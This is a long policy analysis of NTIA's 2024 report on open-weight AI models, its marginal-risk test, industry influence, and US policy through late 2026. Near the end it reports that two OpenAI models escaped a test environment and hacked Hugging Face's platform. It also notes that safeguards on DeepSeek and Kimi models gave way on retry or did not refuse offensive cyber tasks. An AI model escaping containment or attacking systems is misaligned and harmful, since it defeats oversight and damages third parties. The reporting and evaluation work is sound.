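NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" with its use of marginal risk. That agreement was less independent than it sounds. The paper by Kapoor and colleagues has 25 authors, 16 of whom were among the 21 people who signed the Stanford and Princeton comment. Most of the other nine worked for organisations that filed their own comments, including GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, CDT and Meta. Meta's co-author was its vice president Joelle Pineau, so Meta was partly citing its own work when it relied on the paper in its comment.

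Three of the four panellists at the CDT launch (Kapoor, Kevin Bankston of CDT and Peter Cihon of GitHub) were also co-authors, as was Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, who spoke at CSIS. An official who attended both events and then read the comments could have come across the idea many times from one group of collaborators.

Most of the authors were academics or worked for non-profits, and the funders they list are philanthropic programmes and a Stanford grant, so the idea was not an industry product. Few people knew the subject well in 2023, so NTIA would have had trouble assembling a panel of experts who had never worked together. Seger, who was not a co-author and was more worried about future models than the others, still agreed that the marginal risk from existing models was small.

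NTIA also encouraged the agreement it later reported. At CSIS, the moderator asked Travis Hall, who led the work at NTIA, what would make a comment useful. Hall said it would help to compare open models with a baseline and to leave out risks that closed models also pose. A comment that followed this advice would have supported marginal risk analysis. Some commenters were plainly responding to what NTIA had already written. The Open Technology Institute, for instance, discussed marginal risk in its comment and praised the agency for recognising that openness is a matter of degree.

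### How the researchers measure marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time. They applied them to the automated search for software security flaws and to the making of sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Sexual images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups, look for flaws to exploit | People alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
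| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, such as "fuzzers" that feed a program unusual inputs until it fails | People have long used Photoshop and face-swapping software; one bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Describe existing defences | Companies use several layers of security and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
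| Look for evidence that open models add risk | The authors knew of no successful malicious use | Users can fine-tune a model on a particular person, and there are documented victims |
| Ask how easily defences can adapt | Defenders can use the same models, with better access to their own systems | Some models run on a phone, so it is more practical to act against distribution |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep investing and have access to the best tools | Misuse may continue on small or encrypted platforms |
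| Result in February 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

They then used the steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only the study of child sexual abuse material was complete. The other six, on subjects such as biological weapons, disinformation and fraudulent emails, left out at least part of the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that none of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not necessarily mean the studies were flawed.

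The framework has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It covers known kinds of deliberate misuse and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to release a model. The paper also deliberately excludes scenarios in which AI escapes human control, even though Biden's order gave this as one of three examples of dangers. NTIA's chapter on public safety likewise covers only the other two, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

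### NTIA's three conditions

NTIA turned the comparison into a test with three conditions. A risk or benefit counts as marginal only if:

1. it is different in size when a dual-use foundation model's weights are widely available than when they are not;
2. it is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technology, including AI models too small to meet the order's definition;
3. it comes from models released in the future, over and above the open models already in circulation.

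The third condition goes beyond the researchers' proposal. They compared open models with closed ones, older technology or any other relevant reference point, and did not require an assessment to use all of these. NTIA also applied its test to benefits. But its conditions do not mention defences, which take up two of the researchers' six steps, although NTIA discussed them elsewhere in the report.

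The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. Suppose a type of attack causes 10 units of harm a year in a world with only search engines and ordinary software (the figures are invented). Open models that are already available raise this to 14. A new model would raise it to 15 if its developer kept the weights private, and to 17 if it published them.

| Baseline | Harm at baseline | Harm added by publishing the new model |
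|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary software | 10 | 7 |
| Open models already in circulation | 14 | 3 |
| The same new model, kept closed | 15 | 2 |

The last row is the relevant one for deciding whether to restrict this model's weights, because a restriction could prevent only those 2 units. NTIA's conditions are sensible for that decision. Nobody can recall the older models, so the harm they do is no reason to restrict a new one.

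Harm can build up unnoticed over a series of releases. If ten developers in turn publish slightly stronger models and each adds 2 units of harm, the total rises by 20, but no single release looks serious. NTIA made such a buildup easier to overlook when it asked whether future models would present "substantially greater" marginal risks than existing ones. Officials could catch the increase by tracking total harm over several years as well as comparing each new model with the last.

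NTIA's comparison with smaller AI models creates another problem. The researchers' clearest evidence of harm involved sexual images, which people can make with models far below the size threshold in Biden's order. If a small model can make these images as well as a large one, the harm does not count as marginal under NTIA's test. NTIA could still discuss it, and its report has a chapter on societal risks, but a strict reader of the three conditions would set aside the researchers' strongest example. Biden's order is mainly at fault because it limited NTIA's task to large models.

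### Does the test favour waiting until people are hurt?

Seger raised this objection at the launch. She said people who worried about open models were thinking mostly of abilities that might emerge later, so the small marginal risk of current models did little to reassure them. She also thought a lack of visible harm was a poor reason not to regulate. She wanted the government to have policies and thresholds ready in case more dangerous models appeared, and she favoured releasing models in stages, but she did not ask for restrictions on existing models.

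NTIA conceded much of this. Most research on what models can do uses models already released, so it gives little warning about the next one. A restriction on open weights comes too late if a dangerous model is already out, but NTIA wrote that the evidence to justify one might not appear until then unless research and monitoring improved.

Bankston replied that governments had not generally regulated very speculative risks, least of all where doing so could limit access to such a useful tool for knowledge and expression. He also asked what a limit on the largest models would prevent, since smaller models could cause many of the feared harms. Seger agreed about biological risks, but thought a limit based on computing power would be useful for other risks, such as loss of control and highly persuasive AI. Kapoor said society had to prepare for models without safeguards whatever the government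 did, and could stop attacks more reliably at a later stage, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Cihon accepted that caution was needed with the most advanced models, and liked that the order required reports on them without forbidding anything.

These replies are good arguments against restricting the models of 2023 but are less convincing about later models, because screening and other defences take time to build and may not cover a new kind of attack. NTIA gave a better reply. It proposed watching for "leading indicators", chiefly the abilities of the best closed models, because open models would probably match them within months or years. A dangerous ability in a closed model would then be an early warning. This works only if officials can test closed models properly and act before an open model catches up.

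Marginal risk is only a comparison, so it does not in itself favour waiting. The policy depends on what the government does when there is too little evidence to make that comparison. Stanford scholars later urged the "continued open release of foundation models absent evidence of marginal risk" in Stanford HAI's *Response to US AI Safety Institute's Request for Comment*. Someone who feared a catastrophe could accept the same definition of marginal risk and still say that developers should keep weights private until they have shown that the added risk is low. NTIA sided with the Stanford scholars on what to do while evidence is lacking, and with Seger on preparing to change course. Seger made her contribution on stage, so a study of the docket could easily miss it.

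### Meetings, drafts and reviews

NTIA also heard views outside the docket. Hall said at CSIS that his staff had been talking with "lots of folks" since Biden signed the order, and that they were open to more conversations.

NTIA began a series of listening sessions in December 2023. CDT organised one for non-profits in February, and Open Source Initiative's *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models for AI* gives a participant's account of it. The participants spent two hours with NTIA staff and urged them to regulate bad behaviour instead of the technology. The first point in the initiative's summary is that "Open models represent marginal risk". This could mean either that the added risk is what matters or that the risk is small. NTIA used "marginal risk" in the first sense, but an advocate could switch between the two without noticing.

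Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, also moderated a private discussion during the consultation. The Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with Stakeholders on Open AI Models* lists twelve organisations. Half were companies or investors: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Greylock, Meta, OpenAI and Scale AI. The others were CDT, Demos, MLCommons, RAND, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and Upturn. They discussed "marginal benefits and risks", accountability, national security and ways of testing models. The department did not report what anyone said. The companies had opposing interests in open weights, so their attendance alone doesn't show which way they pushed, but they had about an hour with a cabinet secretary, which the 241 individuals in the docket did not.

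Companies could also reach NTIA through research. Steve Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told the CSIS audience that contributors from AI laboratories, universities and civil society had joined its study of how access to models affects risk. NTIA cited that study in its February notice. Kelly had worked on the National Security Council staff until July 2023, so he knew how the White House handled such questions. An agency can therefore absorb companies' views through a think tank report that it cites. None of this is improper, and people who build AI models know things that a study of their risks needs.

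Biden's order was perhaps the most important document in the process, and it was finished before the consultation began. It set the scope of NTIA's report and used the phrase "widely available" weights, which avoided a long dispute about the meaning of "open source". CDT's chief executive said at the launch that her organisation had been among the most vocal in urging the administration to issue an order. She did not claim to have written any of the order, and most of her example concerned civil rights and consumers.

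Other departments could influence the report after the comments closed. The order required consultation with the Secretary of State, and a State Department official, Steve Lang, sat beside Hall at CSIS. Hall said NTIA would write the report and then send it to other agencies for review, so that they would probably agree on its final recommendations. Some of the report's text could therefore have come from the Pentagon or the White House rather than from a commenter.

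| Channel | What is public | What the published accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Events at CDT and CSIS | Speakers and transcripts | Conversations before and after |
| Listening sessions | One participant's summary of one session | Full attendance and who argued what |
| Raimondo's discussion | Attending organisations and topics | Individual statements |
| Other contacts with NTIA | Hall's remark that they took place | Names, dates and subjects |
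| Drafting of the order | The final text, and CDT's support for an order | Who proposed the section on open weights |
| State Department and agency review | The duty to consult, and Hall's description of the review | Drafts and requested changes |

Lobbying disclosures could fill a few of these gaps. Registered lobbyists must report every quarter which agencies they contacted and on what issues, but they need not name the officials or describe the conversations. NTIA's calendars, emails and drafts would be far more informative. Anyone can ask for them under the Freedom of Information Act, although agencies may withhold records of their internal deliberations.

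The missing records matter because private contacts can shape what an agency proposes, as the research on transport rules found. To show influence here, researchers would need both a list of meetings and evidence that NTIA's position changed after one of them, ideally from successive drafts.

### What NTIA already believed

NTIA may have needed little persuading. It said its advice followed "longstanding U.S. government policies supporting widespread access to digital technologies". At the launch, Davidson said that history had shown how closed systems can hold back experimentation and weaken security. NTIA's February notice had three paragraphs on the benefits of open models and one on their risks. Hall, of NTIA, thought Biden had chosen the agency because its mission is a thriving digital economy for everyone, including researchers, non-profits and "excited tinkerers". An agency with that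 mission would probably have advised against immediate restrictions even without the comments, so its decision is weak evidence of their influence.

Davidson and Hall did leave room for another answer. Davidson told the CDT audience that a prominent venture capitalist had compared publishing powerful models to open-sourcing the Manhattan Project. He called the comparison extreme but took the underlying worry seriously. Hall said in March that NTIA had no "predetermined outcome" and asked commenters which abilities should trigger action and what the government could monitor. His first statement is weak evidence, because officials always say they have an open mind. His questions are more revealing, because NTIA's main recommendation in July was to monitor models and prepare to act. Some comments had arrived when Hall spoke, but the agency was already considering this course before the deadline.

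The rest of the government was less friendly to openness. Skowron said every delegation except the American and British ones had praised open source in its speeches at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Lang said he had a different impression, but that American officials were often cautious because such statements could affect the transfer of technology abroad.

Some officials in NTIA's own department were considering controls. A footnote in the joint letter to Raimondo, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, quotes Alan Estevez, the under secretary responsible for export controls. He said in December 2023 that his team was discussing large language models and working on "what's the answer". The footnote also cites a report in *The Atlantic* that the department was considering a blockade on a broad category of general-purpose AI programs. The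 signatories therefore had reason to fear restrictions, which were more likely than NTIA's views would suggest.

The comments could still have mattered a good deal by helping NTIA persuade more cautious departments during the review. NTIA may have favoured openness from the start but still needed evidence and outside support to win that argument. The drafts sent to the other agencies, and the agencies' objections, would be the best place to look for this.

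## What later decisions took from the record, 2025–2026

In January 2025, six months after NTIA's report, another office of the Department of Commerce decided that developers could publish model weights without an export licence. Its reasoning was close to NTIA's, and no later decision has resembled the report more closely. The Trump administration has also supported open models, but it has rarely used NTIA's reasoning, and in 2026 it settled the main questions in private talks with companies.

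### The export rule and the Action Plan

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Alan Estevez, who then led the bureau, had said in late 2023 that his team was working on how to handle large language models. Companies would have needed a licence to send most of the world the weights of very powerful closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Published weights needed no licence. Neither did the weights of closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better.

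The bureau judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. NTIA had been less definite because it thought the evidence was too thin to settle the question. Both offices are in the same department, so the bureau's staff probably knew the report. But American export rules had long exempted published information, partly because of free speech problems like those in the *Bernstein* encryption case, so the bureau could have written the same exemption without consulting NTIA's docket.

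The bureau took outside comments on the rule only after issuing it. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with other countries, neither of which had much to do with open weights.

Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. The order had asked for NTIA's report but had never required anyone to carry out the report's recommendations, so there was no monitoring programme for him to cancel. After the revocation, any such programme would need new support from a President who had just rejected the order that prompted the report.

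In July 2025, the White House set out the new administration's policy in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan supports open models more warmly than NTIA did, on the grounds that they let start-ups avoid dependence on one supplier, suit organisations with data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and are essential to academic research. It also presents American open models as a way to set standards abroad, as Meta had in 2024. It leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer, which was roughly OpenAI's position in the docket.

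These matches are weak evidence of influence, because by 2025 anyone who followed the debate knew the arguments. The White House had also held its own consultation, which drew over 10,000 comments, about thirty times as many as NTIA's. The plan's passage on open models doesn't mention those comments, the 2024 report, or marginal risk. It gives NTIA, which had weighed the risks of open models, the new job of bringing people together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them.

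### The June 2026 order

The administration grew more worried about AI in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its closed model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. In May the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, said a task force from several agencies would test new models before release. The newsletter item *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls this a sharp reversal of the earlier hands-off policy.

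Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary procedure:

1. The government develops a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
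3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

The order mentions neither open weights nor NTIA. It bars using this procedure to create a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. "Publication" should cover weights, though there is no sign that anyone chose the word with the 2024 debate in mind.

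Trump's order does match one request from the 2024 docket, where several commenters had objected to computing power as a measure of risk. The order uses tested ability instead. But officials had a more immediate reason to prefer tests, because they wanted to know which other models had a dangerous ability that one company had just reported.

Some companies seem to have influenced the text of the executive order. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but called it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). PBS reported that the final 30-day review was shorter than some in the industry had expected, but that the full extent of the changes was unclear. The timing is fairly strong evidence of influence, because Trump delayed a decision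 and then signed something narrower. However, outsiders can't compare the two versions, so they can't tell which caller obtained which change.

Ten days later the Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Center for American Progress argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing system, despite what the June order promised.

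The January 2025 rule would have controlled the transfer of closed weights, while the June directive treated access alone to a closed model as an export. A developer who had already published a model's weights could not have cut off access to it, so in practice the strictest control fell on closed models, whose owners could still comply.

### The July letter and who had moved

In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Officials were already declining to rule out action on open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, then said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 through distillation, or training one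 model on another's outputs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports both statements.

Nvidia and Microsoft led the response, Fortune (2026) reported. Their letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and fund shared data and testing tools. The letter had 25 signatures at first, according to The State of AI, and eventually more than 270, by Microsoft's count.

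Its arguments about competition, transparency and innovation moving abroad had already appeared in the docket, as had the claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Its defence of distillation was new. The signatories called distillation a widely used and legitimate technique, and wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws and contracts.

The letter concedes that nobody can control weights after release. It doesn't mention marginal risk, but it asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which leads to much the same policy. It cites no studies, though at two pages it had less room for evidence than Meta's 47-page comment. Officials who relied on the letter would have learned who supported open weights but very little about whether its claims were true.

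At least thirteen of the signatories had filed comments in 2024, among them Meta, IBM, Intel, Databricks, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla, which had helped organise the 2024 joint letter, also signed. The 2024 coalition had asked for less but was broader. The civil liberties groups that had joined it did not sign this time, and no university is on the list.

| Signatory | Position in 2024 | Position in July 2026 |
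|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The country needs open and closed models; closed weights had let it cut off foreign hackers | Joined a warning against "relying solely on closed models" |
| Google | Assess benefits and risks rigorously | Joined the call to avoid premature restrictions |
| Microsoft | Consult open-source communities and adjust policy to the risks | Helped lead the campaign |
| Meta, Hugging Face, Databricks and EleutherAI | Defend open release | The same |

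OpenAI changed its position the most, though it hadn't asked for legal limits in 2024 either. That year it stressed the value of controlling access, but it later signed a letter arguing that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. By then it had published powerful weights of its own, so it stood to lose from a restriction. It also signed late, after the letter had become a public test of loyalty to open models, and signing did not oblige it to publish its best models.

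Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that stayed out. Its chief executive published a reply on 27 July. Anthropic had never advocated a ban, Amodei wrote, and open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or the Chinese army. Instead he asked for three measures:

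- tighter controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against distillation on an industrial scale;
- compulsory safety tests, before release, for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about the balance between attack and defence. He feared that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences would take years to build. OpenAI had made almost the same point to NTIA in 2024. Amodei wanted to settle such questions by testing each model, whereas the letter's signatories had assumed that openness would generally help.

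Critics accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of protecting its business. The suspicion is understandable, since two of its three requests would hold back Chinese competitors. But compulsory tests would also burden Anthropic, and it rejected a ban on Chinese models, which would have helped its business more than anything it asked for. Amodei says he has held the same views for many years, though this cannot be confirmed from the government's brief account of the private discussion Anthropic attended in 2024.

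The companies' public positions also hid disagreement among their staff. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the government to help develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Someone can consistently want both slower research and open weights, but the employees' letter shows that a company's signature does not reliably indicate what its experts fear.

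### A framework discussed in private

On 4 August, eleven days after the Microsoft letter, officials met executives from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to present the testing framework that Trump had ordered in June. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open models from American companies. The government had not yet decided how to treat Chinese open models.

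The exemption may be narrower than these reports suggest. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released". This leaves out the period before anyone has downloaded the weights, the only time a restriction could work well. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials also told the companies they might extend the framework to open models later.

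The exemption could have come about without the letter. The framework was due by 1 August under the June order, and officials had probably written most of it by the time the letter appeared, eight days before the deadline. The administration had also favoured open models since 2025, and a voluntary, confidential review followed by early access for chosen partners does not suit a model well if its developer plans to release it to everyone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Bessent, Trump and the Commerce secretary the week before the letter, but the effect of those meetings is harder to assess because nobody has published what he asked for.

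Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a few dominant closed developers more than Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised Biden's White House on AI, warned that the exemption could help Chinese companies. Both were judging a document the White House did not plan to release. Officials cited national security and said the framework was still changing.

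In 2024 people could read what hundreds of commenters wanted and what NTIA decided, though they couldn't prove that the comments influenced the decision. In August 2026 they could read neither the companies' requests nor the decision. Neil Chilson, who had co-written the Abundance Institute's comment to NTIA, accepted that the tests themselves might need to be secret but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". He had got what he wanted on open weights, so disappointment with the result can't explain his complaint. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

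The private process also left out people who might have given officials useful warnings. A week before the meeting, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's platform. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the models between 9 and 13 July. The incident was a good reason to examine closed models first, and it supported the letter's point that a developer can lose control of a closed model too. It did not show how much harm an equally capable open model would do.

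Support for open weights was uneven elsewhere in the government. A national security technology strategy from August listed 15 critical areas but did not mention open weights, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. But the Department of Energy was promoting them through its Genesis Open Models Initiative, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

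### How much of the monitoring exists

NTIA had recommended that the government collect evidence on open models, evaluate it and be ready to act. By late 2026 the government was collecting and evaluating some evidence, though not under NTIA or in the form it had recommended.

Most of the work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. The Action Plan gave it an odd mix of tasks, including checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, according to ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in a policy database. Those checks have little to do with the risks NTIA was asked about, though the results may be useful. CAISI's security tests are more relevant. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) cites CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models to support the claim that Chinese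 models are much easier to jailbreak or hijack than American ones. CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3.

The best public measure of the lag comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. NTIA had asked commenters for this kind of figure, and they mostly had to guess.

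AISI gave each model two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. The second used simulated computer networks, in which a model had to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One was a company network of about 20 machines, where the attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

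| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Company network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Company network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model, which had more trouble with a long attack. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. Those networks also had no defenders to notice an attack and respond, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, as a determined attacker would.

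The models' safeguards hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks but agreed when AISI tried again. Price was no obstacle either. A long run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

A lag in months has a serious weakness because it measures how quickly open models matched *older* closed ones. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. If the same lag applied to them, an open model would match them between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 seems not to have matched them. AISI and CAISI tested it together and found it the best open model at offensive cyber tasks, but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. It could not complete the hardest exploits, though it helped with the others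 without refusing. Chinese developers had released several newer models by September, so these results may already be out of date.

AISI's figures cover only cyber capability. Its earlier general estimate, based on other organisations' data, was four to eight months, which is broadly consistent with those figures. But a biological risk could follow a different timetable, and defences against it would take longest.

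The June order may accidentally supply another part of what NTIA wanted. The voluntary framework gives officials an early look at the best closed models, which NTIA had proposed watching as leading indicators. A dangerous result could give them several months' warning. But the tests and thresholds are classified, and the government has not said what it would do about open models after such a warning. NTIA wanted officials to be ready to act, and there is less public evidence of that than of any other part of its proposal.

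### Is the evidence still insufficient?

NTIA's finding of insufficient evidence is now out of date on what open models can do. In 2024 commenters could still argue about whether open models would soon be useful to skilled attackers. By July 2026 one had matched a four-month-old closed model on tasks that included some for experts with over ten years' experience. There is much less evidence of actual harm. Laboratory tests do not measure how many attacks open models have caused, or how many flaws defenders have used them to find and repair, and the July letter contained no figures on either.

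NTIA's test of marginal risk gives different results for different models. Publishing an American model about as good at hacking as Kimi K3 would add little risk, because attackers can already use Kimi K3. If the model were as good as Mythos Preview, and no open model had caught up, publishing it would add a great deal of risk. It would permanently rule out the monitoring and access limits that Anthropic had relied on for Mythos Preview.

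The evidence supports a limit on publishing models that are clearly more dangerous than the best open one, at least until defenders have had time to prepare. It gives little support to a general restriction on open weights, or to one on American models that lag behind Chinese ones. Withers put a similar option to NTIA in 2024, with the limit tied to China's best models, and the January 2025 export rule set a similar threshold for closed models. Such a limit would need frequent tests, since the threshold would move every time a Chinese company published a better model.

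### The proposals before lawmakers in December 2026

The White House has gone further since August, though mainly with closed developers in mind. On 29 September it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry, and Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump then put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force that also includes Vance and Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

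Congress has proposals both to help open models and to limit dangerous ones. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, which had also commented in 2024 as BSA, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, arguing that they lower costs across many industries.

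Outside Congress, Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies the protection from antitrust law that they want so they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. Unlike the 2025 Action Plan, both proposals make safety a condition of support.

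The case for limits has gained far more ground than in 2024, when only a handful of commenters asked for them. A Senate draft in September would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

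| Proposal | Sponsors | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government testers inside AI companies; binding safety standards; power to block a release or limit how fast abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | A licence before any advanced model's release, with tests by independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Tests by independent organisations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

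All three bills would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, which advised against immediate restrictions in 2024. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and none has become law.

The power to block an open-weight model is useful only before the weights are published. A law that exempted open models from pre-release tests, as the August framework reportedly does, would remove the only effective chance to intervene. But requiring a licence for every advanced open model, even those that are ordinary by Chinese standards, would impose the burdens that commenters warned about in 2024 and prevent very little harm.

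Timing is the weakest point of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AISI's estimate of how far open models lag closed ones still holds, hacking abilities found only in the best closed models when the bill passed would appear in models anyone could download at least eleven months before those measures began.
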